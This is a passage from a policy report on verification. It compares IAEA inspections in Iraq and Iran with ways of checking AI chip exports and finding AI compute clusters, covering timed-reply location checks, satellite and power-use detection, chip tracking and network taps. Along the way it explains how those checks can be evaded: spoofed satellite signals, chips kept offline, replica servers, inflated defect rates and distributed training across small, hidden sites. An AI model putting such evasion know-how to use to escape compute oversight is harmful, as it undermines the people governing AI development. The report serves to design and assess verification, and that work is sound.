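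In June 2001, foreign authorities seized a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes bound for Iraq. According to the physicist David Albright (2003), Iraq had tried to buy more than 100,000 of them. The tubes were on nuclear control lists because a centrifuge maker might use them as rotors. President George W. Bush and his officials presented them as key centrifuge parts and a sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre rockets.

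The seizure of the tubes was good evidence that Iraq was breaking trade rules. According to a United Nations summary of the IAEA's January 2003 report, the attempted purchase was illegal whatever the tubes were for. But the case for war rested on their purpose, and the people who knew that purpose were in Iraq.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites by 7 March 2003, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. They studied the rocket designs, purchasing records, samples and minutes of committee meetings, and interviewed the staff. Engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and later committees had changed them while trying to make the rockets work. The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed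 the redesign needed to use them that way.

The inspectors checked other claims about Iraqi purchases. Several governments had supplied documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger. The IAEA compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government and found that the documents were not authentic. Three weeks earlier, the IAEA had also reported that inspectors looking into the tubes had found papers about attempts to buy carbon fibre, another centrifuge material, though the specifications did not seem to suit centrifuge rotors. Access to a site had thus given inspectors evidence about trade that border checks might have missed.

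Import records were also becoming a less complete guide to what Iraq could make. Iraq had recently started to form its own aluminium tubes, and it still had plenty of high-strength aluminium from the 1980s. In June 2001 it had signed a contract for a production line for magnets, which some centrifuges need. Inspectors could watch these machines with cameras, but customs officers would have had little to see once the machines were working.

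On 7 March the IAEA reported "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks.

The Iraq Survey Group later reached the same conclusion, finding that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Although the rocket makers had previously used tubes below the standard they later demanded from abroad, the group attributed the higher standard mainly to bureaucratic momentum. The only post-1991 offer of uranium that it found came from a Ugandan businessman, and the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi turned him down. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the investigators also found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991.

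Inspectors had missed documents and equipment that could have helped Iraq start again. Two scientists, including the former head of the centrifuge programme, had kept them. Inspectors also could not establish what Saddam intended. The investigators concluded that he wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, but he had no written plan, and they relied heavily on interviews with his former officials.

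The IAEA's correct answer in 2003 is weaker evidence for inspection than it may seem, because there was no programme to find and even careless inspectors would have reported finding nothing. The work on the tubes is more persuasive, because inspectors had to choose between two explanations of the same purchase and chose correctly. However, they had rights that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides, as well as twelve years of accumulated knowledge.

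### Watching production in Iran

Neither export controls nor routine safeguards revealed Iran's enrichment programme in time, although the Khan network had supplied it. As in Iraq, inspectors learned where to go from an outside lead. In *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei (2003) explained that the IAEA had received information about new Iranian facilities the previous September. He and his colleagues then visited a pilot centrifuge plant.

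The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was meant to make such leads less necessary. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, and the IAEA monitored how centrifuges were made as well as how they were used. Inspectors and cameras tracked the production of rotors (the tubes that spin inside centrifuges) and bellows (the flexible joints in some rotors). The IAEA also monitored Iran's uranium concentrate. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have needed a hidden source of uranium and hidden centrifuge workshops, or would have had to take material from monitored sites.

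Monitoring the workshops gave the IAEA the production figure for the stock account. For imports, the deal set up a procurement channel. When a company wanted to sell Iran listed nuclear or dual-use goods, its government sent a proposal to the Security Council. A working group of the deal's members reviewed it, normally within 20 working days, and made a recommendation. After delivery, the IAEA could check items made specifically for nuclear use, and the exporting state could check dual-use ones.

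The procurement channel was stricter than the Iraqi mechanism because it required permission for sales, not just notice of them. It shared the Iraqi mechanism's main advantage, since supplying a listed item to Iran by any other route was a violation whatever the item's purpose. But governments submitted only a few dozen proposals in the first three years. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, which discouraged companies from selling to Iran. Outsiders could learn little about the size of Iran's programme from so few legal sales, and the channel had no means of its own for detecting smuggling.

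### What Iran's withdrawal cost

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops. In June 2022, it had the IAEA remove its remaining equipment under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium concentrate, and would not be able to restore this knowledge.

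The loss is permanent because each month of unrecorded production adds to the uncertainty about the total. If outsiders estimated that Iranian workshops made between 50 and 150 centrifuges a month, their estimate for the 52 months from February 2021 to June 2025 would range from 2,600 to 7,800. Returning inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them but would have no production record to check the count against. Customs records would help only with imported materials, since Iran makes the centrifuges itself.

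The IAEA could still account for declared uranium. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that more highly enriched material. At 60 per cent, the full 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. No check on Iran's trade could have produced these figures, because Iran had enriched the uranium at home.

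Inspectors also found signs of undeclared work. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes a long investigation into uranium traces that inspectors detected at several undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over such sites broke its safeguards agreement.

The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. A September agreement on how to resume inspections lasted only until November.

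Trade restrictions returned in September 2025, as inspection was failing. The Security Council's earlier sanctions came back into force, and the procurement channel ended. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a statement for Britain, France, Germany and the United States, Farrey (2026) explains that the six restored resolutions require Iran to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work under IAEA verification. Sanctions can make new equipment harder for Iran to buy, but they provide almost no evidence of whether it has suspended this work.

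### What the IAEA can verify now

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). Bushehr uses Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, so it is among the least worrying sites in Iran's nuclear programme.

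The IAEA cannot give the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen Iran's for 17 months. The agency cannot say whether Iran is still enriching uranium or how many centrifuges it has. It also cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

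Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a nearby tunnel complex, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the complex early in 2026, but analysts cannot see what vehicles are carrying in such images.

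Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening its nuclear sites. It has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. This resembles Coe and Vaynman's security problem, since inspectors would find out where the surviving uranium is, and Iran fears that its enemies would use the information. The four Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical or safety reason to stay away. Iran may also have something to hide, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is protecting itself or concealing a violation, much as they could not in Saddam's Iraq.

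Diplomatic pressure has not restored access. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely, because Russia and China opposed the referral and can veto any new measure. At the next board meeting, in November, Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026).

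| Question asked | Answered by trade checks | Answered by domestic inspection | Answered by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Iraq enriching uranium before 1991? | No | Yes, but only after the war | Some details of foreign help |
| Did Iraq make biological weapons? | Partly: it imported too much growth medium | Partly: it could not account for the surplus | Weapons work, until a defection |
| What were Iraq's aluminium tubes for? | Only that Iraq tried to buy them | Rockets | Why the specifications were so high |
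| Would Iraq rebuild after sanctions? | No | No | Saddam's intentions |
| How many centrifuges does Iran have? | No, because it makes its own | Yes, until February 2021 | The number now |
| How much enriched uranium does Iran have? | No | Yes, until June 2025 | The amount and location now |
| Does Iran have secret nuclear sites? | At most, leads from purchases | Partly: uranium traces at several sites | Whether there are others |

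## How far can AI chips be verified as traded goods?

Customs records should be more useful for counting AI chips than they were for Iran's centrifuges, because nearly every country that wants the most advanced chips has to import them.

Nvidia and a handful of other firms, mostly American, design AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory the chips need to run at full speed. A government with access to these firms' records would know fairly accurately how many chips had left the factories. Chips are also easier to identify than aluminium tubes. They have serial numbers, and many recent ones hold a secret cryptographic key, so software can confirm over a network which chip it is communicating with.

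Verifying AI chips becomes difficult after the sale. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At about $37,000 each, three chips carried in a rucksack would be worth over $100,000.

Most chips travel inside servers, which are harder to hide than the chips alone but easy to send as ordinary freight. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed out that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) contrasts this with his testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

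A chip may also pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The distributors are few and large, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the resellers as numerous smaller firms spread around the world.

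American law also applies to those resellers, wherever they are. But Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" that it plans to divert the chips. They must look into warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information, which is a weaker duty than finding out where every chip went.

Finally, a chip can go from a Taiwanese factory to a server plant and then to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. American customs officers then have no chance to inspect it, even if they could identify it.

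### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in China. To check compliance, officials mainly needed to know how powerful a chip was and where it was going. Nvidia soon designed versions for China that stayed just below the limits.

A year later BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, revised the limits. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that exporters now had to notify the government about some chips just below the new threshold. The revision also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. A supplier selling to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, now needed a licence. Officials therefore had to find out who ultimately owned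 the buyer, which a customs officer cannot tell from a crate or its label.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, so that officials could also check a component without which the chips are much less useful. The Biden administration went further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

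That left exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), BIS settled this only on 31 May 2026, when it told exporters that the test had remained in force throughout. In the same guidance, BIS let data centres that might have received unlicensed chips keep using them until further notice.

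BIS filed its latest rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and adds two main controls. (It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.)

One control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. This is a conventional trade check that officials can largely do on paper before the chips leave.

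The other control covers data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing to a company from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The licence is required even if that company never owns or handles a chip.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 chip rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s would reach the threshold. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that operate as a unified whole, which the supercomputer controls of the 1990s had no provision for.

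The data centre control also applies if the use changes after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H200s to serve Thai banks, then rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company a year later. The operator would need a licence for the change, even though no chips had moved. Data centres that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

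The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption makes compliance harder to verify, because an operator could describe other work as product recommendations, and no one could disprove that without knowing what the chips were computing. Exporters must investigate their customers' ownership, but much of the evidence will be in an operator's contracts and server logs abroad, where BIS has no general right to inspect.

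### H200 sales to China

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was tightening these rules, it was also letting more chips into China directly. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, officials now review applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

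The conditions are unusually easy to check. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships for use in the United States. President Trump also imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to buyers abroad.

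Together, the test and the duty bring Taiwanese-made chips through American territory, where customs officers can count them and compare the boxes with the licence. To check the cap, officials need only the company's sales figures. After the chips leave, American officials depend heavily on the buyer's promises about physical security and screening its own users.

China also restricts imports of the chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. If the January rule had applied to all 600,000, its cap would mean that Nvidia had shipped at least 1.2 million H200s to American customers.

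American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a total of American exports to China would include 600,000 chips that no mainland data centre was using. Chinese customs records could correct the figure, but the two governments have no arrangement for comparing their records the way the IAEA compares states' records for uranium. Beijing also appears to want to protect its own chip industry, so its officials have no obvious reason to help Washington track the chips.

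### How many chips do smugglers move?

CSET's interview cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Estimates of AI chip smuggling start from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, of which there were more than ten by October 2026. These give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) then use statistical models to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. The total depends heavily on that hidden share. For example, known schemes that moved 100,000 chips would imply a total of 200,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden, and a million if 90 per cent is.

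CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At the low end, the controls would have kept nearly all advanced American chips out of China. At the high end, smuggling would have been a major source of computing for Chinese AI companies. More prosecutions would raise the minimum but might not narrow the range, since they could reflect either more smuggling or better detection.

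Trade records can nevertheless expose particular routes. *Covert Compute*, Kondi's 2026 report for the research group C4ADS, combines Chinese government records, company registers and trade data from Southeast Asia to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Kondi also investigated who owns an importer that bought $4.6 billion worth of chips. Customs data alone would have shown only that a company had bought many servers, but combining it with ownership records gave investigators a reason to ask who was behind the purchases.

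The criminal cases involve familiar methods. In a Texas case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a company and its owner pleaded guilty after using false paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, is more worrying for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recount the allegation that the men sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

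Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials had hidden location trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. This method works much like the intelligence that led officials to the *BBC China*. Trackers can reveal where a shipment goes, but officials first have to suspect it.

BIS lacks the resources to investigate much more widely. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as small and its technology as outdated. They think even the $450 million that the Trump administration has asked Congress to give BIS for the 2027 fiscal year would be too little. CSET also notes staff shortages and licensing delays. BIS has to license exports, investigate crimes and visit foreign buyers for every controlled technology, so the November rule's new licences may compete with inspections for staff.

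### Checking that a chip is where it should be

Inspectors carrying out an end-use check on a data centre can test a random sample of serial numbers, which is one advantage over the older checks on computers. Suppose a site should hold 10,000 chips and its owner has secretly sold 500. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of picking at least one that is missing. If the owner has replaced the missing chips with replicas and inspectors recognise a replica only one time in five, the chance of detecting the sale falls to about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend checking that the equipment works and examining its labels for tampering.

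Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there. BIS has figures from export licences and shipping declarations, but these show what a company has received over time, not what it holds today. BIS requires inventory logs only from certain approved data centres, which also report twice a year.

Location verification means any method of establishing where an exported chip is now. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judges these methods by whether they are verifiable (officials can confirm the result), accurate (precise enough to tell a permitted location from a forbidden one), secure (hard to fake) and repeatable (officials can check again later).

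CSET considers five kinds of method:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to be examined
- video inspections
- inventory software, which lists the equipment at a site
- geolocation, which estimates a chip's position from satellite signals, from the networks it connects to or from the time it takes to reply to a message

CSET judges that only physical inspections and timed replies meet all four criteria. The other methods are not secure enough, and some also fall short on accuracy or on officials' ability to confirm the result. A satellite receiver, for example, is precise, but someone can feed it a false signal.

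Avellar and Grunewald rate a similar set of methods, including some that BIS could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Little |
| Inspection on site | High | A lot |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | Moderate, to set it up |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate |
| Asking for random chips back at short notice | High | Moderate |
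| Timed replies | High | Little |

The two studies agree on site visits and timed replies but seem to disagree about asking owners to send chips in. Avellar and Grunewald rate random requests as highly effective, whereas CSET thinks mail-in inspections are not secure enough. CSET's caution seems justified for a single request, because sending in a chip shows that its owner could get hold of it, not where it had been. Repeated requests at short notice would be harder to meet if the chips were in another country.

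### How timed replies work

A timed check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, depends on the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back:

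greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. With several landmarks, each reply time gives a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

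Real networks are slower than this because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. If the cable is 50% longer than the direct route and the equipment adds one millisecond, a compliant chip only 600 kilometres away will take the full 10 milliseconds to reply.

Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. A quick reply from the right chip is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean smuggling or just a busy network, and no reply could mean the chip is in China, in a warehouse or broken. Regulators would have to decide how long to wait before treating a missing reply as suspicious.

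Location checks need to be most precise near a border. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China at the nearest point, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark in Hanoi within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a location across the border. If network equipment alone added one millisecond, almost no chip that was really in Vietnam would pass. More landmarks would help, because a chip close to one of them could still reply quickly enough.

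*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes location checks based on signal timing as much less precise than satellite positioning but much harder to fake. It also concludes that companies could probably add these checks cheaply through software alone. This would matter for chips already in use, since a firm can send out a software update but cannot easily replace the hardware.

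The method's security depends on the chip's key and the software that uses it. A determined owner could try to tamper with either, or keep the chip off the network. CSET warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald add that timed checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage, which is when many resales happen.

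Someone also has to notice when a chip is missing. If each owner reports on its own chips, a smuggler who buys them can stop reporting or lie. CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after a resale. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET also wants an independent operator to run the servers, since a chip designer would otherwise be checking its own customers.

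### What it would cost

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips timed replies and physical inspections would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not detect more per dollar in any scenario. This makes sense for a large number of chips, because inspectors have to travel to every site, while a network of landmarks can check an extra thousand chips at little extra cost.

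The result is good evidence about the relative cost of the two methods, but weaker evidence about how effective timed checks would be in practice. A simulation can include only the forms of cheating that its designers thought of. It also cannot predict how many smugglers would give up, and Feldgoise calls the deterrent effect unknowable. CSET expects the main benefits to be investigative leads and higher costs for smugglers.

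It therefore recommends using both methods. Timed checks would cover every chip, and inspectors would visit only where something looked wrong. If 1 per cent of a million chips failed a check, investigators would have 10,000 to explain, but failures concentrated at one address would give them a place to start. However, inspectors need the host government's cooperation to follow up, and a government that tolerates smuggling may not give it.

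### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary must require covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible when the act becomes law. The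 mechanism can be software, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

Much would therefore depend on which method the Commerce Secretary chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, timed signals and company statements. A company's statement would be only a declaration, which officials would still have to test. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them, and considers a year too long to wait.

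The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, replied in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. The two claims could both be true, because feasibility depends on what the system must do. Nvidia's chips may be able to answer a timed message without anyone having tested a system covering millions of chips against determined smugglers.

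Other critics worry more about security. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that tracking would give hackers a new target, and that putting the act into the annual defence bill has limited debate. An independent operator could reduce the risk, and a system that only measures replies need not be able to switch chips off. But a central record of every advanced chip's location would show where the world's largest AI data centres are and how much computing power they have. Foreign governments might object to an American-approved body holding that information, which makes the method more intrusive than its limited physical access suggests.

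Most of the political obstacles are gone. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). By 8 December the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days, though the final votes had not yet taken place.

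### Chips outside the system

The act would at first do little about chips already abroad, because it requires a mechanism only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. If the estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips is roughly right and a chip stays useful for five years, many would still be in use in 2029. Nvidia could add timed checks to older chips through a software update, but holders of smuggled chips would have strong reasons not to install it.

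No export rule requires a Chinese company to report the chips it makes in China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that allowing H200 sales has not altered China's effort to make its own chips. As Chinese factories improve, foreign trade records will cover a smaller share of the country's computing.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers are learning to do more with less computing power. Officials could therefore know exactly how many chips a country has and still misjudge what its AI companies can do with them.

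A chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to a landmark equally quickly in both cases. Telling them apart would require evidence from inside the data centre.

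## How could AI chip clusters be found and their use verified inside a country?

Inspectors have to find the data centres, count the chips inside and then check what the chips are doing. Large clusters are fairly easy to find, and counting the chips requires no new technology. Methods for checking the computation are much less mature, and researchers have mostly tested them on a few chips or racks at a time.

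*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, a division familiar from nuclear inspections. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was what the operator said it was, and they must rule out undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres.

### Searching for data centres

A data centre is easiest to recognise from above by its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how visible this equipment is at sites of different sizes, measured in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. The last two columns of the table show how long each site would need for a large training run if its chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed.

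| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 289 days | 79 years |

The value of a satellite search therefore depends on what a treaty forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A single site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year or longer to exceed a limit of 10²⁶, but a site with 1,000 chips, which would look like a supermarket from space, could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month.

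The evidence that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts is limited. It comes mainly from one open-source image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records could help find AI chip clusters if utilities share them. Unlike an office, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Infrared images can also show a building's waste heat. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use.

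A government that wants to hide a cluster can make all of this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if the owner tried to hide them, though hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on looking for secret data centres, partly because they doubt that inspectors could find a well-hidden one. Chips are also more directly tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would restrict, and few companies make them.

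Their other reason is distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model together. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly, so companies put them close together. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while and exchange much less data. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 chips in total, but each site would draw only about 5 megawatts, too little for satellites to identify it reliably. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres.

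Tracking has to begin with the chips that already exist. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It has placed only 15 per cent of the total in particular buildings, because it looked at just the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has asked about their chips. But inspectors could not ignore the missing chips, because a million H100s could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in three days.

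New chips are easier to track. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to their memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at the chip factories could record each chip and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Their records would give the number of chips produced, which customs records lack.

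Inspectors would also need to check how many chips fail. Suppose a factory makes 600,000 chips and reports that 30 per cent are defective. If the true figure is 25 per cent, the owner can divert 30,000 good chips and the records will still balance. Inspectors would have to test the rejects or watch staff destroy them.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. A known factory in a country that refuses inspectors is a more immediate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. However, they leave politics out of their analysis, and a government trying to build its own chip industry would have strong reasons to refuse.

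### Counting the chips in a data centre

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. Under Scher and Thiergart's low-technology plan, inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Timing how quickly chips reply to a signal, as discussed for exported chips, could later replace some visits, and might reveal only a chip's general location.

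Monitors at the entrances, unlike those at the Votkinsk missile plant, would have to search people and bags as well as lorries. They would also have to check failed chips and their replacements. If 5 per cent of 100,000 chips failed each year, about 14 would leave the building each day and 14 replacements would arrive. An operator could label a working chip as broken and send it out, so monitors would need to test each outgoing chip or keep the broken chips on site.

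Inspectors who count every chip at a site learn how much computing power it has, which may be secret if the armed forces use the site. While walking between the racks, they could also learn how the owner connects and cools the machines.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways, or layers, to check how chips are used. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, so anyone cheating would have to defeat every layer in place. The table also includes limits on the links between chips, which other researchers have studied.

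| Method | Evidence it collects | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A record of the chip's activity | Anything from a count of operations to details of the code, depending on the design |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Fingerprints of the data, and answers to agreed questions |
| Analogue sensors | Power use or electric current | When the chips are working, and in what pattern |
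| Limits on links | Volume of data sent | How much data moves, and when |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Whatever staff decide to report |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Possibly other secrets, if the questions are broad |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, agents, hacking | Whatever the agencies can get without permission |

### Recording the work and re-running a sample

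A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit taps to existing data centres, either where traffic enters and leaves or between machines inside.

The copied data would include customers' questions and company secrets, so inspectors should not see it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes giving inspectors only a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data.

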